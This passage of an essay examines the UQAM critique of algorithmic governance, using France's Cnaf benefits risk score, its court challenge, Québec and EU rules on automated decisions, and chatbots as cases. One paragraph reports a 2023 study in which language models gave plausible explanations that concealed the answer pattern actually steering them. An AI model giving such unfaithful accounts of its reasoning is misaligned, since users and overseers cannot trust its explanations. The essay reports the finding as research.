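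Mondoux's group could reply that a prediction can govern without being right. If bank staff have to follow the score, the applicant doesn't get her loan, however bad the model is. She also can't prove that she would have repaid it, because nobody lent her the money. Widespread faith in numbers would be enough for a regime of truth.

I think this reply works, but it limits what the group can claim. If the power comes from a rule requiring staff to follow the score, the bank or a legislature can change that rule. The group would also have to stop claiming that platforms know people better than people know themselves, and say instead that institutions act as if platforms do.

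### Did parliaments ever debate like this?

The contrast between modern political debate and algorithmic rule depends on how good the debate was. In Québec, women could not vote in provincial elections until 1940. Civil servants and engineers have long settled many questions that few voters heard about, such as interest rates and road widths. A remote village could also go without a bus before algorithmic rule, perhaps because it had too few votes to interest politicians.

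Ouellet's *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), written without Mondoux, deals with this more directly than the joint texts do. Ouellet presents rational public debate as an ideal type, a simplified model that no real society matches. He concedes that the modern world was built on an individualist idea of freedom and on a drive to control nature and social life by technical means, and he asks whether algorithms break with modernity or radicalise part of it.

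His defence is that ideals give people a basis for criticism. Québec's suffragists could point out that an assembly claiming to speak for the people excluded half of them. Ouellet distinguishes power, where a law sets a general norm in advance and people can hold their rulers to it, from control, where algorithmic governance assembles a picture of society from data afterwards and acts directly on conduct. The excluded villagers have no promise of fairness to cite against the bus system, which was presented only as a way to match supply to travel.

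That is a better argument than any story of decline, because it holds even though parliaments often behaved badly. But it needs evidence that the old ideals have lost their force, and some of the evidence goes against it. In Berthier's interview, Durand Folco discusses American systems that score prisoners for parole and says that Black prisoners were less likely to be released as a result. People object to such systems because they still believe in equality before the law, a norm that didn't come from the data.

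### Accountability, or a different owner?

One response to hidden choices is to make the people who run the systems reveal them. A marketing professor argued for this in a 2016 article in *Statistique et société*, a journal of the French statistical society. The professor accepts much of the diagnosis, agreeing that data-driven marketing leaves almost no room for deliberation between measuring and acting, and that nobody has publicly agreed on the categories algorithms use. But the professor argues that critics should do more than denounce these systems, and that companies should have to account for the effects of their algorithms as they do for pollution.

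The article divides the task into an algorithm's inputs, processing and outputs. A company would report how reliable its input data are, given that people lie, leave things out and make mistakes. It would publish error rates for the processing, which it can do without revealing its formula. It would also study the social effects of the outputs, such as discrimination, as drug companies study side effects.

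One of its examples is a system that screens 35 million people for 3,000 terrorists. The system catches 99% of the terrorists and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. That means it finds 2,970 terrorists but also flags about 350,000 innocent people, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. Once that figure is public, people can argue about whether the search is worth it.

The article also describes a conflict that more data can't resolve. Checking that a credit model doesn't discriminate by ethnic origin or health requires knowing the applicants' ethnic origin or health, so ensuring fairness can reduce privacy. The article leaves the choice between the two to ethics. This is a good example of a gap between fact and norm arising within the technology itself, which the UQAM group says eliminates such gaps.

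Ouellet regards demands for transparency as necessary but too liberal, because they leave the deeper structures of capitalism alone. He has a point about their limits, since an audit might confirm that the bus system forecasts passenger numbers very accurately while the village still has to wait for a bus. But the article also raises the question of which "acceptable conventions" the algorithms rest on, and calls for the choice of categories to be deliberative. A critic who wants more public debate has good reason to support that, whether or not capitalism changes.

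Durand Folco and Martineau start from ownership. In their 2023 book *Le capital algorithmique*, and in the interview with Berthier, they argue that capitalism entered a new phase after the financial crisis of 2007–08, in which companies extract data on a massive scale to earn money from them directly and to train AI systems. The 2017 chapter calls neoliberalism the ideology of the whole process. Durand Folco and Martineau argue that algorithmic capitalism grew out of a declining neoliberalism but is already moving beyond it, so the old criticisms are still useful but no longer enough.

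They give a concrete example of what this does to democracy. Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to share revenue with news media, and Meta responded by blocking news on its services there. But Parliament still debated a norm and enacted it, and a private company was powerful enough to punish the country for doing so. Unequal power explains the episode better than the disappearance of the gap between fact and norm does.

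Martineau asks of any system that steers behaviour who decided which behaviour is desirable. He asks this of governments too, and says that during the Covid pandemic committees of experts, rather than elected representatives, defined prudent behaviour. One should therefore ask whether a behaviour is wanted because it is profitable or because it benefits society, and whether the definition is under democratic control. Who controls the definition is easier to investigate than whether politics has ended, since one can usually find out who set a target and whether anybody voted on it.

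They propose that people take over some of the technology, through commons and infrastructure under democratic control, and use less of it overall, a principle they call *technosobriété*. They expect even a post-capitalist society to need AI for some purposes, which public debate would have to choose. Ouellet, too, wants to bring communication technologies back under norms that people define together. Neither they nor Ouellet explains in much detail how a large population would agree on those norms, and the council in the example would still have to decide how many nearly empty buses to run.

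## What the critique implies for automated decisions and AI rules

The 2024 book that Ménard and Mondoux edited, *Intelligence artificielle et société*, deals directly with AI, though Mondoux co-wrote only its introduction. The publisher's unsigned presentation, which gives an idea of their programme, describes machinery fed by "triumphant neoliberalism". It places AI within the symbolic mediations central to social life, where it affects how people picture society and set norms. The book is also meant to examine the roles of ethics and politics, but the presentation takes no position on any particular law.

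The contributors deal with more specific topics. Rouvroy writes about the new spirit of digital capitalism, Lisiane Lomazzi about international AI regulation and what it means for democratic government, and Laurent Jacob about predictive policing. Mondoux helped choose their arguments, but they are not his own. Readers have to infer what his work implies for a benefits score, a statute or a chatbot, mostly from the joint texts of 2016 and 2017.

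### What better systems leave undecided

Suppose a benefits agency pays 10,000 households and has enough staff to check 500 a year for overpayments. Single parents head 1,000 of the 10,000 households, and the agency has overpaid 10% of this group, perhaps because their incomes change often and the rules are complicated. It has overpaid 5% of the other 9,000.

| Invented example | Overpaid households found | Single parents checked | Other households checked |
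|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random checks | about 28 | about 50 | about 450 |
| 500 checks on single parents only | 50 | 500 | 0 |

Targeting finds nearly twice as many overpayments, so an engineer could fairly call it an improvement. But half of all single parents now face a check every year, and 450 of the 500 checked have received the right amount. The agency never checks the other households, which include 450 of the 550 that were overpaid.

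The usual remedies help only up to a point. A more accurate model would spare some of the 450. An auditor could measure the difference between the groups, but someone would still have to decide how much difference is acceptable. Consent means little when a parent needs the money. She might learn from an explanation that her family situation raised her score, which is useful if the agency recorded it wrongly but doesn't help much if the record is correct.

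None of this settles whether the agency should use predictions to choose whom to check, or why it looks for overpayments rather than for people who never claimed what it owes them. This is the main implication of Mondoux's argument that measured facts are replacing debated norms. Accuracy and audits still matter, because the parent with the wrong record would benefit from a correction.

### Ethical principles and Rouvroy's report

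The Université de Montréal initiated the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which took its final form in 2018. Its ten principles include well-being, privacy, equity and responsibility. One principle is that AI systems should be subject to democratic scrutiny, debate and control. Another is that a human being should make the final decision, where time and circumstances permit, when someone's life, quality of life or reputation is at stake.

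The Declaration does more than ask engineers to fix their models, and Mondoux would probably agree with its principle about democratic control. Its weakness is that it is voluntary, so a single parent could quote it to the agency but not use it to make the agency stop.

Two contributors to the 2024 book, Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme, had already argued in *Éthique de l'intelligence artificielle et ubiquité sociale des technologies de l'information* (2021) that ethical work on AI often stays within a limited area of application and misses the wider issues. They still prefer it to no ethics at all. They argue that a position on AI combines an ethical theory with a view of technology, and that the view of technology matters more. Such views range from the belief that technology develops regardless of what people decide to the belief that it is a neutral tool people can use as they like, though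 they note that few people hold either extreme.

The 2017 chapter's discussion of "the end of politics" comes close to treating technology as unstoppable, which would leave little point in making rules. A critic who wants better rules needs a view between this and the opposite extreme.

The Council of Europe asked Rouvroy how Convention 108, its data protection treaty, might change to deal with Big Data. In her report, *Des données et des hommes*, Rouvroy (2016) argues that societies now let automatic systems derive categories of merit, need and desirability from data instead of setting them politically. These categories then govern who gets resources and opportunities. She also contrasts two ideas of data protection. One treats personal data as goods that people could sell. The other, which she finds prevails in Europe, tries to prevent large inequalities of power between those who control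 data and everyone else.

On automated decisions, Rouvroy asks whether people should be able to put on trial "the facts or the conditions of the facts". In the invented agency, a parent who proves that her income was correct is disputing a fact. If she argues that the agency should not treat single parenthood as a sign of risk, she is disputing the conditions. The report also discusses a right, then in the draft revision of the treaty, to learn the reasoning behind data processing when its results apply to you. This right helps people dispute the conditions only if somebody has the power to change them. The Declaration has a principle for this, but a treaty can give people a legal claim.

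### The French benefits score

France has a real agency like the invented one. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) heads the network of local funds, the CAF, that pay family, housing and minimum-income benefits. Every month its algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million risk scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). La Quadrature, a French digital rights association, is one of the organisations suing the fund. It reports that having a low income, being unemployed, or receiving the minimum-income benefit or disability benefits each raises a person's score.

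Cnaf (2026) describes the current model's score as a decision aid for the controllers, the staff who carry out checks. The score does not itself cut anyone's benefits. The local funds also select files for checks because of an inconsistency or a report from a partner or third party.

The fund itself introduced the score, and the score's aim is a good example of a choice that looks technical. Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) presents a strategy based on targeted checks and reports 29.2 million checks in 2025. The funds detected more than €508.8 million of fraud, up about 13% from €449.2 million. If the purpose is to find fraud, those figures are a reasonable measure of success, but they leave out the worry of people who had done nothing wrong and the money that eligible people never claimed.

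The treatment of corrected income declarations in France fits the critique particularly well. France has started to fill in some benefit claimants' declarations in advance, and claimants can report that an amount is wrong. In the minutes of its ethics committee for October 2025, Cnaf (2025) reports that households that corrected at least two quarterly declarations downwards by €150 each were 2.9 times as likely to be in the model's "target". According to the minutes, such corrections are rare and mostly mistaken, so the link may be statistically sound. But a claimant who disputes the record may then look riskier because she disputed it. In her report, Rouvroy sees this capacity to answer back to a description as something that algorithmic optimisation tends to neutralise.

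The fund planned to run two versions of the model side by side from January 2026 to March 2027, one that takes the pre-filled declarations into account and one that does not.

The history of the dispute partly supports the critique and partly complicates it. Cnaf had used such an algorithm since 2010, but outsiders could not read any of its code until 2023, when La Quadrature obtained and published the code of older versions. In the meantime, a member of parliament had asked whether the fund was obeying a 2016 transparency law. Forteza pointed out in *Transparence des algorithmes publics* that the law requires administrations to tell people explicitly when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them.

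On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations took the fund to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In their reply brief, La Quadrature du Net and the other plaintiffs ask the court to annul the director's refusal to abandon the score, relying on data protection law and the principle of non-discrimination. The French ombudsperson sent the court an opinion in October 2025 which, according to La Quadrature, confirmed serious discrimination. Ten more organisations had joined the case by January 2026. The coalition wants the court to refer it to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

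Cnaf says its system combines effective checks with transparency and ethics. Its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes an ethics committee and a charter. On 15 January 2026, the fund published the source code of its current model, which had just replaced an earlier version. In observations to the court that February, La Quadrature du Net (2026) explained that the contested decision dated from the time of the earlier version, whose code it had requested on 28 January. It added that an internal Cnaf study covered both versions. La Quadrature had already told the court that discriminatory effects were recognised in this study.

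The plaintiffs expected a public hearing in spring 2026. In April the fund was still presenting targeted checks as its strategy.

This counts against any claim that prediction has ended politics. Like the critics of parole scores, the plaintiffs appeal to equality, and they have taken their case to an institution that can enforce it. The dispute has also reached the Assemblée nationale, where an amendment proposed that, without specific signs of fraud, the fund should choose people at random and ignore family situation, income and type of benefit. Even the fund's ethics working group discussed random selection in November 2025. According to the minutes from Cnaf (2025), participants thought the debate would be hard to avoid.

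On the other hand, the lawsuit came about fourteen years after the first score, and it required organisations with lawyers and people who could read code. This supports the narrower claim that people debate norms less, or later, when the norms are inside software. The 2016 and 2017 texts lack this sort of evidence.

Getting rid of the score would not guarantee fair checks either. In a separate lawsuit against data exchanges between police and benefit offices, La Quadrature du Net (2026) describes several thousand checks a year that the local funds carry out at the request of the police. The police do not have to justify their suspicion, and La Quadrature documented checks on *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vest") protesters after their arrest at a demonstration. Such requests are at the discretion of the police, and they seem at least as hard to contest as a score. Random checks would avoid both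 problems. They would probably find fewer overpayments for the same effort, as in the invented agency, but a parliament could reasonably accept that.

### What Québec and European rules cover

Since September 2023, Québec has regulated decisions by public bodies and private businesses that are based exclusively on the automated processing of personal information. The organisation must tell the person that the decision was automated, at the latest when it announces the decision. If the person asks, the organisation must also tell them which personal information it used, the reasons, main factors and parameters behind the decision, and that they can have the information corrected. The person must have a chance to submit observations to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision.

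These rules are valuable to someone refused a loan by a fully automatic system, because they let her see part of the profile, dispute it and talk to a person. But they don't require the bank to defend its choice of what to predict, and they cover only decisions made "exclusively" by automated means, which leaves a large gap. If Québec used the French score, the agency could argue that the rules don't apply because a controller decides what happens after the check.

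Québec law is stronger at an earlier stage of the data circuit, when information is collected. An organisation that collects personal information with technology that can identify, locate or profile people must tell them about the technology and how to activate those functions. These functions should therefore be off until the person turns them on. This deals quite directly with the unnoticed collection that Mondoux and his co-authors describe, provided people don't simply tap "accept".

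European data protection law is similarly limited, because its main rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. But in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Cnaf ethics working group recognised a similar risk for its own score, even with a person in the process. France's Défenseur des droits has also asked how substantial human intervention is when an administration calls a decision only "partially automated". If a controller always follows the ranking, their review has little effect on the decision.

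These rules can cost companies a lot. *Décisions automatisées*, a notice from the French data protection regulator CNIL, reports a penalty of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is debatable whether this covers a score that only selects people for checks. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine the quality of their data, keep documentation and design for human oversight. Public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system. People can ask for an explanation of a significant decision based on the system's output, even if an official made it.

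The 2024 text set these rules to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Most of these rules improve how an authority predicts but leave it free to choose what to predict. The impact assessment comes closer to Mondoux's concern, because the authority has to write down the system's purpose and who might suffer from its use. But the authority carries out the assessment itself, and no assembly has to approve the result.

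The Act goes further by banning some uses. Since February 2025 it has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring, as well as predictions that a person will commit a crime when these are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The second ban is narrow, and police can still use many other predictive tools. Even so, elected legislators debated whether prediction should decide a matter and in some cases decided it should not. Anyone who holds that measured facts have replaced law has to explain how legislators could do this. A plausible reply is that the bans are exceptions, and that everywhere else legislators assume the system will exist.

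### Does the account fit chatbots?

Mondoux's co-written texts describe profiles, targeted offers and clicks. Their account does not obviously apply to a chatbot, which answers questions, gives reasons and can change its answer when a user objects.

In the call for papers for its 2025 conference, which four researchers other than Mondoux organised, his research group GRISQ describes conversational agents as relays of algorithmic governmentality. It argues that their playful and familiar manner keeps people talking, so that companies can collect data and sell targeted advertising, and also hides the human labour that trains the machines. The call groups ChatGPT with Alexa and Siri. The commercial argument applies best to assistants funded by advertising. A company that sells fixed-price subscriptions has less reason to prolong every conversation, because it pays for the computing power each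 answer uses.

Chatbots fit the theory better than social media did in one respect. The walker whose fitness app had no record of her sleeplessness may well tell a chatbot about it, and about the quarrel that caused it. This makes the comparison with confession almost literal, and a company could build a much richer profile from what she tells it. But it also weakens the claim that the data circuit cuts data off from their context, because she now supplies the context herself.

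The theory of signs that trigger a reaction without conveying a meaning fits chatbots much less well. A chatbot influences people mostly through meaning, and someone may argue with it for an hour before doing anything. If it changes her mind about a law or an employer, the process looks more like persuasion than like a reaction to a buzzing phone. Persuasion can still be manipulative, but to show that, a critic would have to study what the chatbot wrote as well as what the user clicked.

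The reasons a language model gives for its answers also need scrutiny. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then chose the first option more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models reason far better, but a fluent explanation still doesn't prove what produced an answer. This matters more to a theory about regimes of truth than the profile does, because people can much more easily mistake a correlation for a judgement when it comes with reasons.

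Norms for AI models also come from developers, who write documents about how their models should behave and train the models partly on people's ratings of answers. The ratings resemble a norm inferred from measurement. The documents look more like legislation, because they set out general rules in advance, and outsiders can read and criticise them when a company publishes them. However, no electorate chose the people who write them. Here the idea that norms disappear into facts is less useful than Martineau's question about who decided which behaviour is desirable.

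The 2024 presentation's phrase about symbolic mediations may therefore be a better starting point for analysing generative AI than the older account of profiling. If millions of people ask a few models to explain an election or a new law, those models supply some of the shared meanings through which people picture their society. The worry about profiling was that everyone would get a separate picture, whereas chatbots from a handful of companies may give people rather similar ones.

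The two kinds of system can also work together. A benefits agency could use a score to select a claimant for a check and a chatbot to explain the check to her at any hour. She might find that more helpful than a letter. But where Québec's rules apply, the agency would still have to give her access to a staff member who can review the decision, and a chatbot would not meet that requirement.
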